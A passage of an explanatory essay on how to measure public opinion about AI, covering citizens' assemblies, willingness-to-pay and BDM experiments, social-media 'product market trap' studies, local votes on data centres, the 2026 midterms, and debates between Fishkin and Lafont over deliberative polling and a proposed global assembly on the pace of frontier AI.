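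Organisers could test this without much extra recruiting. The Swiss team had 177 volunteers, enough for four assemblies of 40. Two assemblies could have the same speakers and facilitators, to show how much the conclusions depend on who takes part. The other two could hear from different experts, including some who think AI might escape human control. Salathé would like to extend the process to all of Switzerland's language regions, according to EPFL AI Center. Holding a separate assembly in each region would be a partial test, but if the German-speaking assembly reached different conclusions, it would be unclear whether language, the choice of experts or chance was the cause. Randomly dividing volunteers from a single region would avoid that problem.

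## Does behaviour show what people want?

Polls, deliberative events and assemblies all record what people say, and people lose nothing by answering carelessly. Someone who pays $20 a month for a chatbot gives up whatever else the money would have bought, so they have good reason to work out whether it is worth it. Behavioural data also avoids some distortions of surveys, because nobody has to guess what a question means or pick between two options that a campaigner wrote, and a company's records cover all its customers, including those who never answer surveys. So if people complain about AI but keep using it, an economist could reasonably give more weight to their use than to their complaints.

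That argument is strongest when people choose freely, pay for the thing themselves and bear the consequences alone. Many choices about AI don't meet those conditions.

### What a billion users show

OpenAI reported 1.2 billion weekly users in its *DevDay 2026 Recap* in September 2026. Earlier that year, it had announced passing one billion active users, according to CTV News. Google's parent company, Alphabet, said in October that the Gemini app had more than a billion monthly users, according to PPC Land. The two companies' totals can't be added because many people use both products, and a monthly count includes people whom a weekly count would miss.

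Early in 2026, OpenAI reported more than 900 million weekly users of ChatGPT and more than 50 million subscribers, so only about one user in eighteen was paying. Numbers this large are good evidence that people find chatbots useful at the current price. But most users pay nothing, so for them a chatbot has to be worth little more than the time it takes to use.

People also have reasons for using AI that don't depend on approving of it, such as the fact that others use it. *Understanding U.S. Users' Security and Privacy Transparency Needs for Consumer-Facing Generative AI* (2026) interviewed 21 American users, who mentioned a tool's popularity more often than its fit with their needs. A student interviewed for *Generative AI Usage of University Students* (2026) saw using AI as preparation for a job, since "everyone will be working with ChatGPT or GenAI in the future".

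Some people use AI because their employer requires it, and others because a company has built it into a search engine they already used. Required use isn't always unwelcome, though. PYMNTS's *The AI You’re Given vs. the AI You Chose* reports that 78% of people whose employer gives them an AI tool also use it for personal tasks. Most of them evidently find it useful, although a tool that is already on the screen is also the easiest one to use.

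Non-use is just as hard to interpret as use, so it would be a mistake to count every non-user as an opponent of AI or every user as a supporter. *Generative AI Practices, Literacy, and Divides* (2025) found that of 373 Italians who didn't use chatbots, 222 had decided against it or saw no use for them, while 151 didn't know chatbots existed or couldn't work them.

### How much would people miss it?

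A count of users doesn't show how much they would lose by stopping. To estimate that, Brynjolfsson, Collis and colleagues (2026), in *What is Generative AI Worth?*, asked 1,908 American users in March 2026 whether they would give up all AI tools for a month in exchange for a sum of money. Each person saw one amount, chosen at random from seven between $1 and $500. The share who accepted at each amount gave the researchers a demand curve, from which they calculated an average value of $124.50 a month. For the whole country, that comes to

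$124.50 × 115.3 million users × 12 months = $172 billion a year

By July the estimate had reached $183 billion, according to Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *What is generative AI worth?*. The number of users had grown, but each one valued the tools slightly less.

The median is far lower than the average. Half of the users in March would have given up AI for a month for about $11, but 12% refused even $500. An economist adding up benefits needs the average, because a few people who gain a great deal raise the total. In a referendum, however, each user has one vote regardless of how much they value the tools, so the $11 median is a better guide to how most users might feel about losing them.

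The researchers didn't pay anyone or take away anyone's chatbot, so these figures still only report what people say they would do. Economists have long had the same problem when valuing the environment. People can't buy a clean river, so researchers ask what they would pay for one, and the answers tend to be higher than what people pay when the money is real. This gap is called *hypothetical bias*. *Factors Explaining the Hypothetical Bias* combined 462 observations from 87 studies and found that people overstate what they would pay by a factor of two.

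Halving the $172 billion would leave $86 billion, still about six times the $14.2 billion that Brynjolfsson and colleagues cite as the 2025 worldwide consumer revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft. The correction is crude because the factor of two comes from questions about paying for something, while this study asked about accepting money to give something up. But the conclusion that users get much more from chatbots than they pay for them would hold even if the estimate had a large error.

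*Understanding hypothetical bias* (2018) reviews ways of reducing the bias that researchers have tried across 131 studies. In one, called "cheap talk", they warn respondents beforehand that people tend to exaggerate. They can also ask respondents how certain they are and count only the confident answers.

### Making the choice real

A more direct remedy is to make people act on their answers. The usual method is the Becker-DeGroot-Marschak procedure, published in 1964.

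1. The participant states the most they would pay for something.
2. The experimenter draws a price at random.
3. If the price is no higher than the participant's bid, the participant buys at the price drawn. Otherwise there is no sale.

The bid determines whether a sale happens but doesn't affect the price. Suppose a month of chatbot access is worth $12 to someone. The table shows what they would gain or lose from three bids.

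| Price drawn | Bid of $8 | Bid of $12 | Bid of $16 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| $5 | +$7 | +$7 | +$7 |
| $10 | $0 | +$2 | +$2 |
| $14 | $0 | $0 | −$2 |

Someone who bids $8 for an item worth $12 to them may miss a bargain, and if they bid $16, they may end up paying $14. Bidding their true value of $12 never leaves them worse off than either. Economists call a procedure *incentive-compatible* if people do best by telling the truth.

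Researchers already use such procedures for AI. In *PRISM-X* (2026), participants bid for weekly subscriptions to four AI models, knowing that they would get access to one of them if their bid for it was at least what it cost the researchers to provide. The instructions explained why bidding honestly was the best strategy, and participants answered two questions to test their understanding.

But people don't always follow the incentives. *The Becker–DeGroot–Marschak Mechanism is not Generally Incentive-Compatible in Practice* reports that the highest price in the range tends to influence sellers' asking prices, although it shouldn't matter to someone who knows what the item is worth to them.

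Even an honest bid for an AI tool shows only whether someone expects the tool to help them. In *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* (2026), people bid for the use of an AI tool that might help them win $0.50. Someone who bids $0.25 presumably thinks the tool has at least an even chance of working, but they might still prefer that it didn't exist.

### Products that people would pay to get rid of

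Economists had usually assumed that a product doesn't affect people who don't use it. Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues (2025) tested that assumption with TikTok and Instagram in *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps*. A student who dislikes Instagram may still join because everyone else's plans and gossip are on it. If enough students do this, many could be using a product they wish nobody had. The researchers call this a *product market trap*.

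More than 1,000 American college students took part. After practising on a ride-sharing app, users of each platform answered three questions about closing their accounts for four weeks:

1. How much would you need to be paid to close your account while everyone else keeps theirs?
2. How much would you need if the researchers also offered to pay all the other participants at your university to close their accounts?
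3. How much would you pay, or need to be paid, for all the participants at your university to close their accounts, including you?

*Product market traps in social media* (Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues, 2026) used the Becker-DeGroot-Marschak procedure, so students knew that their answers could lead to a real offer. The table gives the average value that users in the study placed on four weeks of access. A negative value means that they would pay to have the platform shut down.

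| Situation | TikTok | Instagram |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Everyone else stays | $55 | $47 |
| The others also get an offer to leave | $39 | $37 |
| All participants leave together | −$24 | −$6 |

About 90% of users put a positive value on access to the platform when everyone else stayed, but 60% of TikTok users and 46% of Instagram users put a negative value on it when the alternative was for everyone to leave.

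These answers are consistent, because being the only person without TikTok is worse than living on a campus without it. In the researchers' framework,

value of access while others stay = value of using it − value of being left out

with both values on the right measured against a campus where nobody uses the platform. For TikTok, the average user's value of using it is −$24, so

$55 = −$24 − (−$79)

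The average TikTok user is $24 worse off than if the app didn't exist, but would be $79 worse off if they were the only one without it. A study that asked only about quitting alone would have reported the $55 difference as a benefit.

When the researchers ran the same experiment with map apps, users valued the apps positively even when the alternative was for everyone to give them up, and only 5% said they would prefer a world without them. This weakens the objection that students used the third question to express disapproval of technology companies. Students might also have doubted that a mass shutdown would happen, since the researchers had promised to carry it out only if they recruited two-thirds of the students at a university. According to Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues' 2023 working paper, participants in the Instagram experiment put the chance at about 45% on average, and those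 who thought a shutdown more likely were even more negative about the platform.

The sample is a bigger weakness. The working paper reports that only 57% of TikTok users and 46% of Instagram users agreed to take part. Of the Instagram users who refused, 39% said they would prefer a world without Instagram, compared with 57% of those who took part, so the experiment probably overstates how many students feel trapped. The survey answers also don't fully match the payments, since only 33% of TikTok users preferred a world without TikTok but 60% put a negative value on four weeks of it. Perhaps many students would welcome a month's break but not a permanent one.

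### Is AI a trap too?

The closest study of AI is *Social Dynamics of AI Adoption* (Bursztyn, Imas and colleagues, 2025), which asked parents to bid for a three-month premium AI subscription, worth $60, for their teenager's education. In the main experiment, 993 American parents gave a separate bid for each of four situations, in which 20%, 40%, 60% or 80% of teenagers in their state used AI. Only the bid for the situation closest to reality counted.

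Bids rose by an average of $1.83 for every 10 points of use by other teenagers. Between 20% and 80%, that makes

6 × $1.83 = $11

which is an increase of more than 60%. Parents might have taken AI's popularity as a sign of quality, but a follow-up experiment found that telling parents about higher use didn't significantly change how good they thought the product was.

The researchers also told about half of the parents about a field experiment in which students who had used AI for a semester did nearly 20% worse in quantitative reasoning once they lost access to it. The warning made these parents much more pessimistic about AI's effects on learning. It hardly changed their bids, but it raised the share who would have preferred that no student be allowed to use AI, which was 57% in this group and 44% among parents who had heard only about AI's benefits for writing and language.

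A company that tracked subscriptions would have concluded that the warning had no effect, although it had turned a minority for a ban into a majority. The bids are still better evidence than the support for a ban, because the bids involved real money and the ban was only a survey question. The students had offered to pay for a campus without TikTok, but nobody asked the parents to pay for a school without AI. Among parents who wanted a ban but let their own teenager use AI, the most common kind of reason was the fear of falling behind or something similar, but only about a fifth gave it.

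A teenager's position at school also depends on how well others do. Someone who uses a chatbot to plan a holiday loses nothing when a neighbour does the same, so for that person AI is probably more like a map app than like TikTok. An office worker competing for promotion is more like the teenager. To find out how common each case is, researchers could ask workers how much they would need to be paid to give up AI while their colleagues kept it, and then how much they would pay or demand for all their colleagues to give it up too.

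### What would people pay for safety?

Nobody can buy protection from an AI catastrophe for one household, so there are no purchases to study. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) instead calculates how much a hypothetical planner who cares about everyone's welfare should be willing to pay. Under one set of assumed preferences, the planner would give up 70% or more of yearly consumption to remove a 10% risk of immediate extinction. Under other assumed preferences, the planner would either refuse to build transformative AI or give up almost all consumption to avoid the risk. Because these results depend on assumed preferences, they can't show what the public would pay.

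Researchers could learn more by asking people whether they would vote for a yearly tax to fund independent safety testing, with the amount varying at random between $10 and $500. The answers would be subject to hypothetical bias, perhaps more than answers about cleaning up a river, because people have a better idea of what they would get from a clean river than from safety testing. But comparing the share who say yes at $10 with the share who say yes at $200 would show how quickly support falls as the tax rises, which asking whether safety is important can't show.

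### Votes on data centres

Ballot measures avoid one weakness of consumer choices. The result applies to everyone in a town, so voters don't have to worry that they will be the only ones to go without. *Voters favored limiting data center development* (Bonatesta, 2026) reports that Americans voted in 41 local contests about data centres on 3 November 2026, and favoured limiting development in 40 of them. They approved 27 measures that limited data centres or expressed opposition to them, including five complete bans and twelve partial ones. The exception was Harwood, North Dakota, where voters rejected a review requirement for certain developments, including data centres.

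These votes are strong evidence about the places that held them, because they were secret and had consequences, and anyone registered could take part. But the places weren't a random sample of the country. A measure usually reaches the ballot where a project is planned or opponents have organised, so 40 out of 41 doesn't mean nearly every American town would vote the same way.

Voters who rejected data centres were not necessarily against AI. The contests took place in ten states, and *Data centers were on the ballot, and voters sent unmistakable message* (Betz, 2026) links the results to electricity costs, land use and local control as well as to the expansion of AI. *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects* (Mahoney, 2026) puts more weight on utility bills and pollution, which Black environmental organisations had campaigned about for years.

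Electricity bills can turn people against a data centre whatever they think of AI. A large data centre may need new power stations and transmission lines, and if the utility spreads the cost over all its customers, households pay more even if nobody in them uses a chatbot. A data centre that streamed films would cause the same problem. Someone who uses ChatGPT every day can therefore vote against a data centre without inconsistency, since the chatbot will work just as well if the company builds somewhere else. For the same reason, a local ban is a weak way to slow AI, though people who want to slow it may have no other measure to vote for.

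The polls don't show whether electricity costs or concerns about AI matter more to opponents of data centres. Opponents most often cited electricity costs, but in the AI Policy Institute's survey, opposition fell when guardrails for AI were attached. A change in who pays for the electricity would be a better test. Early in 2026, the Trump administration had reportedly drafted a voluntary agreement under which AI companies would pay the full cost of generating power for their data centres, according to Transformer's *Alex Bores wants to fix Dems’ AI problem*. If opposition fell sharply wherever companies kept such a promise, and stayed high elsewhere, electricity costs would probably have been the main cause.

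### The 2026 midterms

Democrats won both houses of Congress on the same day. Candidates of both parties had campaigned on job losses, children's use of chatbots and the electricity bills that people blame on data centres, according to the law firm WilmerHale's *The 2026 Midterms and AI*. But votes also reflected views on prices, health care, the president and other issues, and an election can't separate those reasons as a conjoint experiment can.

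The AI policy newsletter Transformer wrote in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* that AI didn't seem to have decided how people voted, except in some local races and ballot measures. That fits the surveys in which few people named AI as their main issue. Transformer also reported that the AI industry's campaign groups did poorly, while groups that favour safety rules did well.

These groups' win records are weak evidence of what voters think about AI, because the groups choose which candidates to support. A group that backs favourites will usually have a good record, as will one that backed more Democrats than its rivals did in a year when Democrats won widely. The money also reflects donors' views more than voters'. By the early primaries, the industry-backed group Leading the Future had raised more than $50 million for candidates it considered pro-AI, as Transformer reported, and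 Anthropic had given $20 million to Public First Action, a group on the safety side. To estimate how candidates' positions on AI affect votes, a researcher would need to compare candidates who took different positions in otherwise similar districts.

Some political actions take little more effort than answering a poll. Build American AI, an industry campaign group, has publicized a list of more than 500,000 supporters. According to Transformer, the group spent at least half a million dollars on ads to recruit them, or about a dollar a name. As evidence of public opinion, the list has the same weakness as a petition.

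## Which kind of opinion should guide policy?

Suppose 60% of people tell a pollster they want more powerful AI banned, but only 40% of a representative sample want this after a weekend of briefings and discussion. A government that wants to respect public opinion could follow the poll or the sample. It could also publish the sample's reasons and leave the decision to voters and their representatives. Each option has serious defenders. The choice matters most when discussion changes many minds, as it may well do on superintelligence.

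### Opinion as it is

The best reason to follow ordinary opinion is that governments impose laws on people as they are, not as they would be if they were better informed. Elections already work this way, since people get one vote each whether they have read every manifesto or none. A government that ignored polls because respondents hadn't thought enough would have to explain why the same people's votes give it a mandate.

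With AI, the alternative to following the public is often following a few executives. In *AI Governance Is Being Decided Now*, Austin (2026) quotes Sam Altman's view that people should "accept some bad things happening" in return for what AI can offer. Austin objects that nobody elected Altman to make that choice, and cites a Wall Street Journal poll in which 57% of Americans favoured immediate federal regulation and 63% favoured a pause in AI development and data-centre construction to allow time for safeguards.

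Those two figures also show why legislators can't turn poll results directly into policy. A pause is stricter than most regulation, and the government would probably need regulation to enforce it, yet the pause was more popular. Perhaps the mention of safeguards made the pause attractive, or perhaps some people distrust the federal government. Frazier writes in *Citizens’ Assemblies in AI Governance* (2026) that polls provide "only broad indicators" of how the public may judge different proposals. For example, support for a ban in the AI Policy Institute's survey was 63% or 21%, depending on the alternative.

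A broad indicator can still count against a policy. *Multiple Polls Find Most Americans Think AI is Moving Too Fast* (Hendrix, 2026) reports that in five national polls from 2026, between 55% and 77% of adults thought AI was moving too fast or should slow down. President Trump rejected a slowdown in September, saying that "whoever wins AI, wins". A president may have good reasons to overrule the public, but these polls make it hard to claim that the public wants AI to move faster.

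People who had no opinion before the pollster called are a harder case, because a government that follows their answers isn't respecting wishes they already had.

### Opinion after deliberation

Fishkin, who developed the deliberative poll, thinks considered judgement should carry more weight. One vote among millions almost never changes a result, so most people have little reason to study AI policy, and ordinary polls collect their impressions of headlines. Fishkin compares the two kinds of opinion to a jury's votes before and after a trial, and nobody would want to convict on the first vote.

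One of Fishkin's examples is a 2011 deliberative poll on pensions in Japan. Support for a system in which workers would invest for their own retirement fell from 69% of participants before deliberation to 29% afterwards. In his account, participants had realised that they would bear the investment risk themselves. If the rest of the public would have reacted the same way, a government that followed the first figure would have given people a system they didn't understand and wouldn't have wanted if they had.

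In *Can Democracy be Deliberative & Participatory?*, the philosopher Lafont (2017) accepts that a deliberating sample can show what most people would think if they were informed, but denies that this gives the sample a right to decide. If that right came from being well informed, specialists would have a better claim, and organisers should perhaps exclude anyone with a personal stake, as courts do with jurors. If it came from resembling the public, deliberation would weaken the sample's claim, because it moves the members' opinions away from everyone else's.

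This dilemma may be less serious than it looks, because Fishkin can value both representativeness and knowledge without maximising either. A sample that is fairly representative and fairly well informed could be a better guide than an expert panel or an ordinary poll.

Lafont's argument about disagreement is harder to answer. Suppose an assembly votes 60 to 40 to slow AI down. The minority heard the same evidence, so people who weren't in the assembly can't be sure which side they would have taken. In *Against Anti-Democratic Shortcuts* (2020), Lafont calls accepting the result "politically blind deference", meaning that they have no reason to expect the decision to match their own interests, values and aims.

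That goes slightly too far. If the sample is representative, someone who knows only the result has a 60% chance of having been on the winning side. But people usually know more than that about themselves. Say that two-thirds of the members worry mainly about jobs, and 75% of them vote to slow down. The other third care most about new medicines, and 30% of them vote to slow down:

2/3 × 75% + 1/3 × 30% = 60%

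A patient waiting for a new medicine would probably have voted with the minority. Organisers could publish breakdowns like this one to help people judge whether the majority shares their values. But Lafont points out that people who check this are relying on their own judgement instead of trusting the assembly.

Fishkin's most ambitious answer is to let everyone deliberate. *Scaling Dialogue for Democracy* (2025), by Fishkin and colleagues, describes a 2021 deliberative poll on climate and energy in which an automated moderator ran discussions for 962 Americans in 104 groups. Participants' opinions changed significantly on 66 of 72 proposals. The software could in theory handle any number of groups, but the roughly 260 million American adults would fill about 26 million groups of ten. If only keen people joined, the result would no longer represent the public.

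### Informing the public without deciding for it

Lafont would use small deliberating groups to improve public debate. If a group disagrees with majority opinion, its reasons can help a minority challenge that opinion. If the group and the public agree with each other but not with the law, politicians can no longer dismiss the public as ignorant. That could happen with AI if an informed sample also wanted slower development. If the public has no opinion because it doesn't know what is at stake, the group can draw attention to the issue. Lafont gives gene editing and international trade agreements as examples, and the pace of AI resembles both in some ways.

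Lafont also argues that public understanding protects a good policy better than a well-informed body can. The philosopher Philip Pettit had worried that politicians would exploit anger over a horrific crime to demand harsher sentences, and proposed that a commission of experts and members of the public oversee sentencing. She replies that no such campaign would bring back the death penalty in European countries, because most people there have firmly rejected it. A limit on AI could come under similar pressure if a rival country announced a breakthrough, and voters who had never understood why the limit existed would have little reason to defend it.

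Governments can ignore advice, and Fishkin worries that deliberative polls would go back to being "mere talk" if they only advise. Lafont expects campaigners, the media and referendums to give recommendations some force. She would also accept some decision-making power, such as letting an assembly screen citizens' proposals before they go to parliament.

Robert Goodin, another political theorist, argues that there are many reasonable ways to take account of other people's judgement without deferring to it blindly (Goodin 2020, *Between Full Endorsement and Blind Deference*). Lafont agrees, and says she doesn't object to delegation itself. So in practice, she and her critics disagree more about whether assemblies' influence should bypass the public than about whether assemblies should have influence. But persuading a whole country can take years, and decisions about AI may be needed sooner.

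### A global assembly on the pace of AI

Hélène Landemore, a political theorist at Yale, and Audrey Tang, Taiwan's first minister of digital affairs, want a global citizens' assembly to help set the pace of the most advanced AI. They made their case in *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI* (Landemore and Tang, 2026) on 23 September 2026, eleven days after Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, called for slower progress and Altman agreed. Landemore and Tang argue that such agreement isn't enough. Each company fears that its rivals will carry on, and the American and Chinese governments fear the same of each other.

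They compare the situation to the stag hunt from game theory. A group of hunters can catch a stag only if they all keep to their posts. Any of them can leave to catch a hare, which is a smaller but certain meal, and then the others get nothing. Here is the same problem for two AI companies, with invented numbers for the first company's gains.

| First company's choice | Rival slows down | Rival races |
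| --- | --- | --- |
| Slow down | 10 | 0 |
| Race | 6 | 6 |

If *p* is the chance that the rival slows down, slowing down is worth 10*p* on average and racing is worth 6. The company should therefore slow down only if *p* is above 0.6. More rivals make this harder. If five rivals all have to slow down, and each independently has a 90% chance of doing so, the chance that they all do is

0.9⁵ = 0.59

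which is just too low. Nobody in this example wants a race, but they may have one anyway because they don't trust one another enough.

Landemore and Tang conclude that the companies and governments need assurance more than they need a world authority to compel them. Assurance requires a way to verify what each company is doing and a witness whom every side believes. Anthropic and OpenAI have promised outside evaluators the kind of access employees have. But Landemore and Tang doubt that evaluators engaged by the companies and using risk limits the companies set could reassure a competitor, let alone a rival government. They therefore propose an assembly that reflects humanity's diversity and is independent of companies and governments.

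The argument depends on everyone preferring a shared slowdown to winning. If racing while the rival slows down were worth 12 instead of 6, the first company would race however much it trusted the rival, and a trusted witness wouldn't help. Trump's remark about winning suggests that the US government may see AI this way. Kornbluh (2026) reports in *Democracy needs a faster way to control AI* that Trump also said in China that the United States opposes "anything to control" the technology. An assembly might still make that position harder to defend politically, but it couldn't inspect an American laboratory without permission.

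Keeping the assembly independent would also be difficult. Someone would have to pay for it, choose its experts and make sure that members from authoritarian countries could speak freely. AI companies already fund research in this area, according to the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI and Democratic Publics*, which criticises the field's focus on random selection and deliberation. If the companies funded the assembly too, its judgements about their conduct would be less credible.

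Governments might also object to the makeup of a global assembly. If an assembly of 200 people matched the world's population, about 36 members would come from India, 34 from China and 8 from the United States. Those shares are fair to individuals, but Congress is unlikely to let such a body set limits for American companies. Many voters might agree, since support for international coordination fell sharply in Fathom's survey when the question mentioned giving up American control.

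Lafont's argument applies especially strongly here, because no world electorate could approve the assembly's decisions or vote out the people who made them. Yet she also thinks that small deliberating groups could do the most for democracy in international negotiations, where the public often doesn't know what governments are deciding. Her argument supports an assembly that publicises the choices and the reasons for them, but not one whose conclusions bind people who never had a chance to debate them.

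Time is another problem, as Landemore had acknowledged a month earlier in a separate plan, *How To Give Everyday People A Say In AI Governance*. Under that plan, AI systems would first ask hundreds of millions of users what they want from the technology and draft a statement within months. Live online discussions would then test the draft. National assemblies, ideally with referendums, would inform a global assembly that could replace the draft. The result wouldn't be legally binding.

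Landemore concedes that the first draft would have limited legitimacy, but points out that early democratic constitutions excluded women and later generations corrected this. The comparison isn't very reassuring, because the United States took more than 130 years to give women the vote nationwide. The drafting could also distort what people said. Landemore cites an investigation by The Economist, which found that the values reflected in AI models are often more extreme than those of the average person in any of 88 countries, and that the models tend to narrow the range of moral views.

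### Which questions should experts answer?

Ordinary citizens can't judge many of the factual questions about transformative AI, such as how likely a system is to escape human control or whether a safety test would detect deception. But how much danger to accept in return for earlier medical advances is a value judgement. So is Altman's view that some bad things are worth accepting, and knowing how to build AI doesn't give anyone special authority on such judgements.

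Xiyue (2026) uses a similar distinction in *What an AI Citizens’ Assembly Should—and Should Not—Decide* to divide the work among assemblies, specialists and officials. Assemblies would decide what society values and how much risk it should bear, and would later review whether institutions had acted legitimately. Specialists would diagnose technical incidents, which requires speed, expertise and sometimes access to dangerous information. In an emergency, officials would act within limits that an assembly had helped to set in advance.

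The division is sensible, but the tasks overlap. Members reviewing an emergency would need to know what officials could have known at the time, some of which might be secret. The witness that Landemore and Tang want would have the same difficulty. An assembly can say what pace is acceptable, but it would need independent evaluators to check whether a company was keeping to it.

Surveys show that experts and the public disagree more about AI's likely effects than about policy. In 2024, Pew surveyed about 1,000 American AI experts and 5,400 other adults. It found that 56% of the experts and 17% of the public expected AI to have a positive effect on the country over the next 20 years, while 39% of the experts and 64% of the public expected job losses. But similar shares of both groups, 56% of the experts and 58% of the public, worried more that the government would regulate AI too little than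 too much.

Experts' knowledge is a reason to take their forecasts seriously, though someone who designs AI models isn't necessarily an expert on employment. Experts' circumstances may also affect their answers. In the same survey, 76% of experts expected AI to benefit them personally, compared with 24% of the public. Both groups could be right, since experts earn their living from AI. Not everyone in the industry wants to press ahead, however. Landemore and Tang report that more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies have called on the US government to support an international slowdown.

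The public can also help decide which dangers experts should study. Brian O'Neill, a computer scientist at Quinnipiac, says the September Quinnipiac University Poll shows that Americans are much more worried about people using AI to harm others than about AI itself threatening humans. An assembly briefed only on loss of control would not hear about the danger that worries people more.

When experts disagree about the facts, the public needs to decide how to handle that disagreement as well as how much risk to accept. Suppose an assembly decides that no company may release a system with more than a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing a catastrophe. Three evaluators then put the chance at 1 in 10,000, 1 in 5,000 and 1 in 50. Two of the three estimates are below the limit, but the average is about 1 in 150, well above it. The assembly would have to choose whether to go by the majority, the average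 or the most pessimistic evaluator. Experts can explain what each rule would mean, but the choice depends on how cautious people want to be.
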